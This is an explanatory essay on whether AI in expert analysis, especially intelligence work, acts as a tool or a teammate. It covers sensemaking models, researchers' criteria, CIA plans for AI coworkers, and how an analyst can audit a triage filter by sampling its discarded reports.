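# AI as a tool and AI as a teammate in expert analysis, and what the difference means for oversight

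## What analysts do and where AI enters their work

Expert analysis means reaching a judgement about a situation from evidence that is incomplete and often partly wrong. Intelligence analysts do it when they tell a government what a rival state is preparing, security analysts when they decide whether a series of odd log-ins is an intrusion, physicians when they make a diagnosis, and researchers when they explain a result. People in all these fields now work with artificial intelligence (AI), which can serve as a tool or as a teammate. As a tool, it does a bounded task that a person sets, such as sorting alerts, and the person uses or discards the output. As a teammate, it helps reach the judgement, taking some initiative over many linked steps towards a goal it shares with a person, though researchers disagree about what a system must do to count as a teammate. How likely a person is to notice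 the AI's mistakes depends on which role it has.

### The sensemaking loop

Suppose that ships, fuel trucks and soldiers are arriving at a foreign port in unusual numbers. An analyst has 10,000 reports that might be relevant, including notes on satellite images, shipping records, intercepted messages and local news. She must say whether the activity signals a military move, when it could also be an exercise or a commercial rush that happens to coincide with a change of garrison. Most of the reports are unrelated to any of these explanations.

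Analysts do sensemaking, which means building an account of a situation from incomplete evidence by moving back and forth between data and hypotheses. *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (National Academies, 2019), a research agenda for US intelligence, treats all of the analyst's duties as aspects of sensemaking. *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993), from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, gave an early definition of sensemaking as the search for a representation of the data that lets a person answer the questions a task poses. A representation can be as simple as a table or a timeline, and people switch to a new one when it makes some part of the work easier.

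In 2005, Pirolli and Card turned this idea into a model of intelligence work in *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology*. They drew on cognitive task analysis, a method for finding out what experts attend to and decide on the job, and on sessions in which people thought aloud as they worked. They took a basic cycle from Russell and colleagues. The analyst picks a representation, enters data into it, notices the items that do not fit (the "residue"), and uses these to find a better representation, until it covers enough of the data. Pirolli and Card built two larger loops around this cycle. In the foraging loop, the analyst searches for information, filters it, and reads what is left to extract the parts that matter. In the sensemaking loop, which shares its name with the whole process, the analyst develops a mental model that fits the evidence.

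In the port example, foraging starts with a search for the names of the port and the ships. The analyst puts a few hundred hits into a working folder and copies passages from them into an evidence file, such as reports of a fuel delivery or a cancelled ferry service. She then arranges the passages, perhaps by date or military unit. Her hypotheses become more definite at this point, and she tests them by asking what evidence each would lead her to expect. An attack would need a landing force with ammunition and field hospitals, while an exercise often comes with a public warning to shipping. Her evidence file mentions none of these, but she did not look for them in her first search, so she goes back to the 10,000 reports with new terms. After repeating this process several times, she judges that an exercise is more likely than an attack, assigns a level of confidence and writes up her judgment.

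The draft then goes through review. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute described two rounds in *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024). In the first, called coordination, other teams and agencies confirm that the draft conveys current views accurately and that nobody else is writing the same paper. Supervisors, editors and sometimes executives then go over the logic and wording. US rules also require analysts to set out their sources and how much confidence they place in them.

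Work like this is sustained analysis, in which an analyst pursues one question over many steps and early choices shape later ones. The search terms the analyst chooses on the first morning determine which passages can reach the evidence file, and those passages make some hypotheses look natural and others far-fetched.

Pirolli and Card offered the model as a preliminary generalisation, when there were few experiments on intelligence analysis. They warned against generalising from one type of analyst to all, because analysts who work with human sources have very different tasks and skills from those who work with financial data. Analysts also collect, read and write at the same time, so their work is messier than the model's two loops.

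### Where AI enters the loop

Pirolli and Card identified seven places where technology could help analysts most. Four are in foraging, and all four concern the time and effort it takes. Software can do a quick, rough scan of a large body of material so that analysts closely read only the parts that merit it. Highlighting can speed up the search for names and numbers. Software can also reduce the time analysts lose when a new task or an odd piece of data distracts them, and the time each follow-up search takes.

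In the sensemaking loop, the difficulty comes from the limits and biases of the analyst's own thinking. People can keep only so many hypotheses and pieces of evidence in mind. They tend to read new data as a match for the pattern they expect, and they neglect evidence against the hypothesis they favour, which Pirolli and Card considered the usual cause of faulty analysis. Pirolli and Card looked for displays that show more at once, help in generating a wider range of hypotheses, and ways of directing attention to the evidence that tells hypotheses apart. Such help affects the analyst's judgement more directly than faster reading does, and it can change what the analyst thinks is going on at the port.

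Nearly two decades later, SCSP and its Australian partner went through the analyst's workflow in workshops with national-security and technology experts. They focused mainly on large language models, AI systems that produce text, and found a possible use for them at almost every step.

The first step is triage, which ranks or sorts incoming items by how urgently they need a person's attention. Participants thought that AI could detect patterns in a mass of text, or a sudden spike in reporting, faster than a person could. An analyst can still scroll down to a report about dock cranes that triage ranked 9,000th, but filtering removes items the system judges irrelevant, so normally no person sees them. Practitioners at the workshops warned against screening out all but the most relevant content, because analysts build their expertise partly by reading material that turns out to be tangential.

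For researching and arranging evidence, the workshop report covered software that extracts names and relationships from text and recognises objects in images. For forming and testing hypotheses, it proposed AI that generates scenarios, looks for fallacies in an existing argument, or supports methods such as the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst compares several explanations against the same evidence. For writing, the options ranged from a system that advises while the analyst drafts to one that drafts the whole piece. SCSP also saw room for savings in review, where several people now repeat much of the same work.

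The workshops took place in November 2023 and February 2024, and their assessment of what AI can do is out of date, though their list of steps has held up better. Participants agreed that AI would not replace analysts "for now", and they thought it could not see new connections between scattered facts as experts do.

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied the same process in the US Air Force. Its report *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis* (2021) describes analysts too busy with routine tasks to do larger strategic work. It concludes that AI would not solve this unless people with the right skills and training worked alongside it. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) mapped the service's sensemaking process, identified the most serious difficulties and matched AI capabilities to them.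 They paid particular attention to how analysts combine several kinds of intelligence to find and track targets.

Warren and colleagues advised that, at the start of the loop, somebody has to build good datasets and attach the right metadata, the labels that record what each item is, before an algorithm can sort anything usefully. They saw a continuing place for expert systems, an older form of AI that applies explicit rules, in this and other work. On judgement, they noted that analysts who understand the limits of a system's training data can anticipate its errors. If a system has learned only from pictures of commercial harbours, the port analyst should expect trouble with naval ones. Because analysts are tired of new tools, Warren and colleagues recommended AI that fits existing workflows and needs little training support. They also asked the Air Force to plan for the possibility that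 AI will weaken analysts' sensemaking skills. RAND considers the approach applicable to any organisation that does sensemaking.

An AI system doesn't necessarily go through the loop the way a person does. In *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026) gave GPT-4, a language model from 2023, ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot. They compared its output with earlier work by online crowd workers who had no expertise. The crowd covered 17 relevant facts, all in full, but only 4 of the 15 hypotheses in the answer key. When simply asked for hypotheses, GPT-4 covered 10 of the 15, 6 of them in full, but only 6 facts, none in full. When asked to follow set steps, it covered 9 facts but only 3 hypotheses.

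GPT-4 also merged the stages, extracting facts while it selected documents and forming hypotheses while it extracted facts. One small dataset and an old model are weak evidence of how a current system would score. But if current systems also merge the stages, a reviewer will have fewer intermediate products to inspect, such as an evidence file that someone compiled before settling on an explanation.

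### Four functions, each with its own degree of automation

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. Each can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so asking whether a machine or a person does the analysis is too coarse. A ship-tracking system may collect every position report without human help while a person still works out what the positions mean.

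In the port case, acquisition covers collecting and sorting the reports. Analysis covers arranging them and comparing the traffic with what is normal for the season. Selecting a decision means choosing among the explanations and settling on a level of confidence. Carrying it out means issuing the warning or directing a satellite to look again. These stages match Pirolli and Card's loops only loosely, because testing a hypothesis involves both analysis and more acquisition.

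Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An analyst whose reports arrive already sorted has less to read, but she now has to consider whether they were sorted well.

### Three arrangements for the port question

An AI filter scores each of the 10,000 reports for relevance and passes a few hundred to the analyst, who does not see the others. She still does all the work from the evidence file to the written judgement.

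In joint problem-solving, the analyst and the AI work on the question together for a week, both framing it, proposing explanations and revising each other's work. On Monday the AI might suggest that a change of garrison would explain the soldiers, and the analyst might ask for evidence against that idea and then drop the idea. On Thursday she might rewrite a paragraph the AI drafted, and the AI might point out that her version contradicts the timeline they agreed on two days earlier.

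In delegation, the analyst gives the AI the whole question, along with a goal and limits, such as which sources it may search. The AI returns a draft with a judgement, a level of confidence and references to the reports. The analyst then decides what to do with it.

| Function | Filter | Joint problem-solving | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | AI selects, analyst reads the selection | Both search | AI |
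| Analysing it | Analyst | Both | AI |
| Selecting a decision | Analyst | Both propose, analyst settles | AI proposes, analyst accepts, amends or rejects |
| Carrying it out | Analyst and reviewers | Analyst and reviewers | Analyst and reviewers |

Agencies have begun to use AI for more than filtering. *Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis* (Vogel, 2026) reports that AI is in use or under consideration at the tactical, operational and strategic levels of analysis. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), CIA deputy director Michael Ellis expects "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. The report in the headline is a case of delegation, more extreme than the port example if no analyst amended the draft.

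The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* lists the tasks the CIA plans to give its assistants: drafting assessments, verifying findings and identifying trends. Ellis also said that people would still make the important decisions. Neither outlet describes the subject or quality of the AI-written report, so it is unknown how well the delegation worked. Ellis uses the word "co-worker," but an assistant that drafts and verifies on request could still be a tool.

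### What there is to oversee

Oversight is a person's real ability to understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system contributes. An analyst who has the authority to overrule the AI, but only ten minutes to check its work and no access to its sources, has very little oversight.

Intelligence work had a version of this problem before AI arrived. In *AI and Expertise*, a 2026 essay published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin describes intelligence itself as a delegation. Decision-makers have others observe and interpret for them because they cannot sit in on another country's deliberations. The minister who receives the port judgement cannot read 10,000 reports either, but he can ask the analyst why she discounted the fuel deliveries, and she may remember.

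The arrangement determines what a checker has to examine. When the AI filters reports, the most serious errors are the relevant reports it discards, which the analyst never sees. Someone has to read a sample of the discarded reports to estimate the filter's recall, the share of relevant items that it lets through. In joint problem-solving, the analyst follows the argument as it develops and can object at any turn, but she also has to check the framing of the question and the list of hypotheses, both of which came partly from the AI. When she delegates the work, she receives a finished text, and to check more than its style she must open the sources and go through part of the loop herself.

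Even that effort may fail for some AI findings, because they rest on patterns that no person can verify by hand. For such cases, SCSP suggested that agencies treat the AI as they would a human source, judging it on its record, looking for corroboration elsewhere and spot-checking randomly chosen inputs. The Air Force official Luke Cropsey preferred to restrict AI to narrow uses. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argued that people then keep "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like and can second-guess the system. A port filter is nearly narrow enough, since an analyst who samples the discarded reports can usually tell within a minute whether one matters, but she has no comparably quick way to check a draft about another government's intentions.

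## How researchers tell a tool from a teammate

Most people would call the port filter a tool. A system that drafts a judgement about another government's intentions is harder to classify. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) write in *Working With AI* that the field has no agreed way to separate the roles an AI system can have in a work group. The dispute continues in a set of essays, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like* (2025), which the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published online in June 2025 and in its June 2026 issue.

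### Two pictures from the 1960s

In 1960, anyone who wanted a computer's help had to define the whole problem in advance. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) wanted people and computers to work together much more closely. He illustrates the problem with a commander who tries to direct a battle by computer. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer, a 20-foot sheet of numbers that arrives after the battle is over.

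Licklider wanted the computer to help while the person was still working out what to ask, which he called the formulative part of a problem. He compared this to thinking with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own" (quoted in Tong, 2026, *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*). But he left people to set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, and gave computers the routine preparatory work. An AI system that suggests a change of garrison to explain the soldiers at the port is forming a hypothesis, which Licklider reserved for people.

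In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out to make the individual more capable of approaching a complex problem, understanding it and solving it. As Tong describes his framework, designers have to develop the computer together with the person, the language in which the person structures ideas, the methods of work and the training. In 1968, Engelbart demonstrated some of the technology, including hypertext, live text editing and the mouse.

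Tong traces the whole argument over tools and teammates to these two works, but overstates the difference between them by casting Licklider's computer as a "co-equal" partner and Engelbart's as an extension of the person. Licklider's computer leaves the goals, hypotheses and evaluation to someone else, so it is hardly an equal. Engelbart wanted technology to help people isolate the significant factors in a situation, which goes well beyond clerical work. The two did differ in where they looked for improvement, Licklider in the exchange between person and machine and Engelbart in the ability of the person using the machine.

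### The criteria now in use

Researchers draw on seven criteria to tell a tool from a teammate: breadth of task, initiative, interdependence, a shared goal, persistence over time, two-way communication, and influence on how the problem is framed. No definition uses all seven.

The survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) quotes a definition by Seeber and colleagues in which machine teammates do a wide range of work. The teammates draw inferences, find information that tests an assumption, argue for and against propositions with evidence, propose solutions to unstructured problems, and take part in decisions alongside people. These activities cover most of the sensemaking loop. The port filter does only the first, drawing an inference when it estimates whether each report is relevant.

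*Tools or Teammates* (McCarthy, 2023) proposes a two-step test that combines initiative and interdependence. James McCarthy developed the test with Lillian Asiala, his colleague at the company Sonalysts, and proposed it to a group of specialists in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. The first step is autonomy. They count technology that needs human supervision as automation, and so as a tool, while an autonomous system makes decisions or takes actions within a set domain and can respond to problems it has not met before. Guy Boy (2025), in *Is the machine a partner or a tool*, draws a similar line between rigid and flexible systems. The second step in McCarthy and Asiala's test is that a teammate must also coordinate and cooperate with others. The port system would show initiative if it noticed that no report mentions field hospitals and searched for them unasked. If it also left out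 the sources the analyst had already covered, and she planned her next search around its results, the two would be interdependent.

Nancy Cooke, who studies teams at Arizona State University, answered McCarthy with the definition of a teammate from research on human teams. A teammate belongs to an interdependent group whose members have different roles and responsibilities and work towards a common goal. By this definition, a machine can be a teammate without resembling a person. Cooke suggested thinking of machine teammates as another species. McCarthy had mentioned search and rescue dogs, which other researchers cite as an example. Cooke added that calling a machine a teammate does not put it in control.

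Christopher Miller, another member of the group, agreed that machines can be teammates but pointed out that a lever nearly fits the same description. It is separate from the person who pulls it, has a different role, and serves the same goal. Miller thought the difference probably lay in how complex a machine is and how independently it acts. His example is a good reason to give a shared goal little weight by itself, because anything built for a purpose serves its user's goal. The criterion is more useful if it also requires the system to change what it does when the goal changes. If the minister starts asking how long the soldiers will stay instead of whether an attack is coming, a teammate would have to drop some lines of enquiry and start others.

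Rix, whose 2022 work Hoffmann and colleagues summarise, distinguishes tools from teammates by the direction of communication. With a tool, a person gives instructions and the system carries them out. When people see an AI system as a teammate, Rix expects the interaction to run both ways. Rix also associates teammates with proactive behaviour and with building a relationship. For example, a search assistant that only returns documents about "the port" is interacting one way, but it begins to interact both ways if it asks whether the analyst means the naval or the commercial harbour.

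Persistence matters because people need time to learn how to work together. Tong describes a partnership as mutual adaptation, in which the person's understanding of the AI's abilities and the AI's model of the person's goals both change. The result is a shared mental model, meaning that both sides have overlapping expectations about the task and who does what. This requires the system to retain something from one session to the next. *AI as Teammate or Tool* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on AI that supports decisions and found that static interfaces are among the factors that limit its usefulness.

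The remaining criterion, influence on framing, goes back to Licklider's formulative part. Michael Rayo of Ohio State University argued in the same discussion that a machine that takes in data and presents a conclusion belongs in a different category from one that does not. Such a machine can change how people detect events and frame a problem. Rayo considered the word "tool" dangerous because it hides these effects. If an AI system opens its first summary of the port with "possible invasion force", the analyst may spend the week testing that idea and never ask about the garrison.

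Researchers also differ on how closely a machine must match a human colleague. Sarkar (2023), quoted in the review *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), would ask whether it behaves like a human collaborator "in all important respects". Few AI systems would pass, however one reads that phrase. The review also covers researchers who require neither perfect nor humanlike performance. Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is no AI in Team*, accept that AI lacks humanlike shared understanding but still count it as a possible team member, because they think collaboration can rest on complementary strengths. A chat model that argues about evidence comes close to meeting Seeber and colleagues' standard but may still fail Sarkar's test, so researchers who agree on what the model does can still disagree about whether to call it a teammate.

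### What a system does and how people regard it

Most of these criteria are functional. They concern what a system does, so an observer could apply them from a record of the work without asking anyone how it felt. O'Neill and colleagues, who reviewed 76 studies of people working with autonomous agents, use a definition of this type. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as one in which people and autonomous agents depend on each other, have distinct roles and work towards shared goals, and the agents interact independently with the rest of the team. This definition requires a minimum level of agency, so software that acts only under someone else's control does not qualify as a teammate, however useful it is.

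Other definitions of a team set no such threshold. Chen and colleagues compare several and rate them by how much collaboration and autonomy each involves. Human-machine teaming, the more general term, rates high on collaboration but only low to medium on autonomy. Human-autonomy teaming, the term O'Neill and colleagues use, rates high on both. A system that works closely with an analyst but waits for her instructions could therefore belong to a human-machine team without being an autonomous teammate.

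Perceptual definitions depend on how people regard the system. The best known comes from Wynne and Lyons, who in 2018 defined "teammate-likeness" as the extent to which a person sees an agent as a teammate "rather than simply an instrumental tool". Hoffmann and colleagues set out the concept's six dimensions: the person sees the agent as able to act for itself, well-meaning, interdependent with the person, emotive, communicative and synchronised with the rest of the work. A system can score well on some of these and badly on others. In the discussion that McCarthy started, Lyons wrote that many machines are tools but may be "teammate-like" at times.

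A system's design affects whether people see it as a teammate. In a study by Tokadlı and Dorneich (2022), people rated an AI system as more teammate-like when it gave cues about its actions within the work environment than when it worked separately on a screen. Autonomy also matters, but apparently only up to a point. *Is it me or is it us* compared agents with no autonomy, partial autonomy and high autonomy. With partial autonomy, participants saw the agent more as a team member and felt more dependent on each other's work than they did with none. Raising autonomy from partial to high made no measurable difference, although a functional definition based on autonomy would separate the two versions. Participants' comments suggested that beyond partial autonomy, collaboration and humanlike cues mattered more.

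Hoffmann and colleagues found a clearer mismatch between how an AI system works and how people see it. They asked people to imagine a working day in recruitment or research with the help of an AI system. One group read about a system that communicated and worked interdependently with them, and the other about one that helped in a more mechanical way. Participants then rated the system on a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate). On average, both groups rated it closer to a tool than a teammate. The average was 30.6 for the teammate description and 27.7 for the tool description, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

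The 150 or so participants only read about the system, and the teammate description left out emotion, which is part of Wynne and Lyons's concept. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast may have been too weak. Even so, the result fits reports from people who used real systems. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), a study of writing with an AI agent, participants judged the agent mainly by how they used it and tended to call it a tool even when its design was more humanlike. Hoffmann and colleagues also measured tool and teammate perceptions on separate scales and found only a weak negative correlation (−0.21), so the two do not seem to be simple opposites, and a person may hold both at once.

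People can also overestimate what a machine does. Stephanie Tulk Jesso of Binghamton University, another participant in the 2023 discussion, cited an experiment in which giving a self-driving car a human name and voice increased people's trust in it and their belief in its competence. Samu and colleagues describe a "fluency trap" in decision-support AI, in which trust often rises but decisions do not improve. The word "teammate" may also influence users, though *What's in a Name* (2026) notes that the term has spread faster than the evidence about it.

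For oversight, the functional definition is the better starting point because what needs checking depends on the work the AI did, even if the analyst thinks of it as just a search tool. Her perception still matters because it affects whether she thinks to check. An analyst who regards the system as a tool may inspect the facts it retrieved but overlook that it also chose the question.

### Four systems compared

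Examples make the criteria easier to judge. An alert filter treats security alerts much as the port filter treats reports. A search assistant answers an analyst's query with a ranked list of documents and a short summary. A chat model becomes more than a tool when an analyst returns to the same conversation for a week, using it on the port question from the first search to the final draft.

The CIA's planned "AI coworkers" are harder to classify as tools or teammates because the agency has described them only in outline. In a speech at an SCSP event on 9 April 2026, Ellis said that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. It would help draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment), edit text for clarity, and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, its rules for sound analysis.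 It would also assist with triage and flag trends for analysts to review. A slightly longer version of the article in Government Executive (2026) adds that people would remain part of the process.

| Criterion | Alert filter | Search assistant | Chat model used for a week | CIA coworker, as described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of task | Scores and discards | Finds and summarises | Any step from search to draft | Triage, trends, drafting, editing, checks |
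| Initiative | None beyond its fixed rule | Little; answers queries | Some; offers ideas unasked, but only when she writes to it | Some; flags trends |
| Interdependence | Analyst relies on it, with little in return | Low; needs her query | High; each builds on the other's last step | Moderate; analysts review its work |
| Shared goal | Fixed in advance | The current query | The port question, as it changes | A finished assessment |
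| Persistence | Runs daily but does not follow a case | Often one session | A week, if it retains the conversation | Unclear |
| Two-way communication | No | Limited | Yes | Unclear |
| Influence on framing | Indirect, through what it removes | Indirect, through ranking and summaries | Direct | Possibly direct, through draft judgments |
| Closer to | Tool | Tool | Teammate | Tool, on most criteria |

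These classifications apply to a use of AI, so the same system can be a tool in one use and a teammate in another. If the analyst asks the same chat model to translate one customs notice and then closes the window, she has used it as a tool. The filter meets almost none of the other criteria for a teammate, but it has some influence on how the analyst frames the problem. If it discards the reports about the garrison, she is less likely to consider a change of garrison. An agency that checked only its "teammates" for this kind of influence would miss the filter.

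The CIA's label, "coworker", suggests a teammate, but triage, editing and checks against a standard are bounded jobs that suit a tool. Drafting key judgments is the exception, though much depends on when the AI does it. If an analyst has already concluded that the port activity is an exercise and wants help with the wording, the AI is close to an editor. If the AI writes the first version from the evidence file, it has proposed an answer before she has settled on one. Ellis's assurance about thinking is easy to accept in the first case and much harder to accept in the second.

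Ellis said that within a decade the CIA will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" and officers will manage teams of AI agents. Such agents would probably cross O'Neill and colleagues' threshold of agency. Whether they would be teammates in Cooke's sense depends on how the officers work with them, since a manager who only delegates may contribute very little to the reasoning. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in mid-2026 that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*).

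Press accounts of the CIA's first AI-generated report differ on how much people were involved. Semafor describes a report written without human involvement. The Decoder, relaying Politico, calls it "fully autonomous", and OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies* repeats Politico's phrase "first-ever autonomous intelligence report". Defense One and Government Executive say only that the agency used AI to generate a report. Even if the report was "autonomous", an officer could have chosen the question and the sources, or an editor could have reviewed it before anyone relied on it. Until the CIA explains who did what, the report is poor evidence that the agency's AI already works as a teammate.

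## The case for keeping AI a tool

Some researchers think AI should stay a tool even where it could do more. They argue that if a system does one bounded task, someone can measure how often it fails, someone is responsible for its settings, and a person still makes the judgement. The best-known advocate is the American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. In 1997 he publicly debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, arguing for software that people could understand and control, while she favoured software agents that use their knowledge of a user's interests to take the initiative.

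### High automation with high control

Shneiderman does not object to automation itself. His *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions and argues that a design can be high on both. A single scale from manual to automatic makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control. *Human Centered AI* (2021) gives the example of the digital camera, which contains a lot of AI but lets the photographer take the picture she wants. He calls such devices "supertools".

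Whether the port filter is a supertool depends on its design. Suppose it scores all 10,000 reports without help, but the analyst sets the cut-off, sees the scores and can open any report it discarded. She then has a lot of control over a highly automated system. If the supplier hid the scores and fixed the cut-off, the filter would be just as automated, but she would have far less control.

Shneiderman wants people to control the machines they use because they are responsible for what happens, so they must be able to anticipate what a machine will do. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* quotes him as wanting designers to offer "predictable and controllable devices for which they can take responsibility". He also wants AI systems to keep activity logs, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct failures and near misses. He expects others to share responsibility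 with the user. Engineers have to test the system, managers have to pay for safety and report failures, and independent bodies have to certify the results.

He blames stock-market flash crashes, fatal accidents with self-driving cars and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes on designs that put autonomy first. These cases are good reasons to worry about machines that act before anyone can correct them, but they are weaker evidence about an AI that only writes text for an analyst who has a week to think.

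His account of how machine learning fails is closer to her work. Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to predict flu outbreaks from people's searches. It worked for a while, but then people began to search differently, Google revised its search algorithms, and the predictions became so inaccurate that Google closed the project. A port filter trained on last year's reports could lose accuracy in the same way if shipping agents started using a new form.

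Shneiderman also warned that machine learning may not recognise the absence of an expected pattern. At the port, the best evidence against an attack was that no report mentioned field hospitals. The warning still applies to a classifier that scores one report at a time. It applies less well to language models, which can list what an attack would require and compare the list with the evidence.

### Why "partner" may mislead

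Engineers had modelled joint work between people and robots on human teams. In 2007, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass used research on human teams to examine what a teammate needs. They concluded that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them from the team. They recommended that designers look for other ways to organise people and robots.

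If Groom and Nass are right, better performance alone won't make a machine a teammate. An analyst can usually guess how a colleague will judge a theory, because she knows how he thinks and what he stands to lose if he is wrong. She has no such basis for guessing what a language model will do. But Groom and Nass drew their requirements from human teams, and critics of the tool position question that starting point. According to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, these critics think the tool position confuses teammates *of* humans, which cooperate with people on interdependent problems, with *human* teammates. Similarly, in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023) think many arguments for tools confuse how people perceive an AI system with what the person and the system achieve by interacting.

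Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, objects to calling AI a partner. "When we say 'partner', we anthropomorphize AI and that's a mistake," he said in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?* In his view, people have to consider a human partner's feelings, but only the answers matter with AI. He would treat AI as a powerful tool whose input people weigh carefully. He accepts that the relationship can be symbiotic, to use Licklider's word, but not that it is a partnership.

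He also gives practical reasons. A system may answer a question very well and then make egregious errors when someone rewords it slightly. Its explanation of an answer may not reflect how it reached that answer. If the port analyst asks a colleague why he discounted the fuel deliveries, his reply is at least some evidence of his reasoning. A chat model's reply to the same question may be a plausible story composed afterwards, and she is more likely to believe it if she thinks of the model as a partner. Etzioni also says that some doctors discount AI findings too heavily, so calling AI a tool does not by itself produce the right amount of trust.

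Others worry about who gets the blame. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan warns in Strategic Finance's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* that people who treat humanlike robots as teammates may become emotionally attached to them and wrongly expect them to take responsibility. Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson argue in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023) that "collaboration" assumes two parties of similar status. AI systems are commercial products, and Evans and her co-authors think transparency and respect for human dignity may require a sharp line between real and "faux" peers. An analyst who signs the port judgement can lose her job over it, and calling the software a teammate does not transfer that risk to it.

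### From score to queue

A triage classifier, a program that scores incoming items by how likely they are to matter, is the clearest example of a tool's practical appeal.

People have to train the classifier first. Analysts might read 2,000 old reports and label each one relevant or irrelevant. The program then finds features that separate the two groups, such as words, places or types of source. Grossman and Cormack, who study document review in lawsuits, describe this as an algorithm that learns from a training set and human judgements. Before anyone depends on the classifier, developers use it to score labelled reports that were kept out of the training. They compare the scores with the labels to estimate how many relevant reports it would miss.

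The classifier gives each new report a score, say from 0 to 100. A report of ammunition crates on the pier might get 94 and a review of a harbour restaurant 3. Someone must then choose a threshold, and in legal work this is usually the person in charge of the case, according to *Evaluate Classifier*, a manual from the software company Reveal. If the threshold is 70, as in the manual's example, reports with that score or higher go into the analyst's queue, highest first. The software either lists the rest below them, which is triage, or hides them, which is filtering.

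In this illustrative example, 100 of the 10,000 port reports are relevant. At a threshold of 70, the filter has a recall of 90%, so it passes 90 of the relevant reports and discards 10. It also passes 500 irrelevant reports, which are false alarms. The analyst reads the 590 reports that pass, about 15% of which are relevant, and does not read the other 9,410.

Whoever sets the threshold decides whether a missed report or a false alarm is the worse mistake. If lowering the threshold to 50 raised recall to 96% but let in 1,900 false alarms, the analyst would have to read 1,996 reports, 1,406 more than before, to find 6 more relevant ones. This would waste her time on a routine weekly summary, but she might gladly accept it if the reports concerned a possible invasion. The classifier contains no information about how much an invasion matters, so a person has to make the choice, and that person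 can explain it later.

She can also miss relevant reports as she reads. If she recognises only 90% of those in her queue, she ends up with 81 of the original 100. Grossman and Cormack call the recall of the whole review "end-to-end recall", and an agency that tests only the software will overestimate it.

### What an audit of the discards can find

To check the filter, the analyst can read a random sample of the 9,410 discarded reports. Suppose she reads 500, nearly as many as were in her queue. That is about 5.3% of the discarded reports, so each of the 10 relevant ones has a 94.7% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that the sample includes none of them is about 0.947 to the tenth power, or 58%.

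| Discards read | Share of the pile | Relevant reports found, on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.3% | 0.5 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 1.1 | 32% |
| 2,400 | 25.5% | 2.6 | 5% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she has to read about 2,400 discards, a quarter of the pile. Adding her queue brings the total to almost 3,000 reports. The filter still saves her from reading about 7,000, not the 9,410 it seemed to save.

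A small sample also gives a crude estimate. Each relevant report in a sample of 500 stands for about 19 in the pile, so she cannot get an estimate equal to the true recall of 90%. Her best estimate is 100% if she finds none, about 83% if she finds one, and about 70% if she finds two.

An agency that runs the same filter every day can spread the work by reading some discards each day and combining the results over several months. It then learns the filter's average recall, provided that neither the filter nor the incoming reports change much. They may change, as Flu Trends showed. The minister also wants to know about this port this week, and an average is of little help with that.

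Even so, the tool view has an advantage here, because the analyst can calculate how weak her audit is and decide whether to do a better one. She needs a random sample and enough knowledge to recognise a relevant report, but she doesn't need to know how the classifier works. If she delegated the whole question, the result would be a single judgement, and she would have no set of similar items to sample from.

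### The same audit in legal review

Lawyers have used this kind of audit for years. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over its relevant documents, often from more email than anyone can read, so lawyers use software to find them. They then check the discarded documents with an elusion test. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* defines the test's sample as a random selection from all the documents that the party does not plan to hand over or have a person review. The share of relevant documents in the sample estimates elusion, the share among all the discarded documents. For the port filter, the true elusion is 10 in 9,410, or about 0.1%.

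e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) describes one version, a pass-or-fail test. The reviewer picks the highest elusion she would tolerate, calculates the sample size from it, and passes the review only if the sample contains no relevant document. If the review passes, she can say with a stated level of confidence that elusion is below her limit, but the pile may still contain relevant documents. If the port analyst reads 500 discards and finds nothing, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 55 relevant reports remain. But if she has found 90 and missed 54, her recall is only about 62%.

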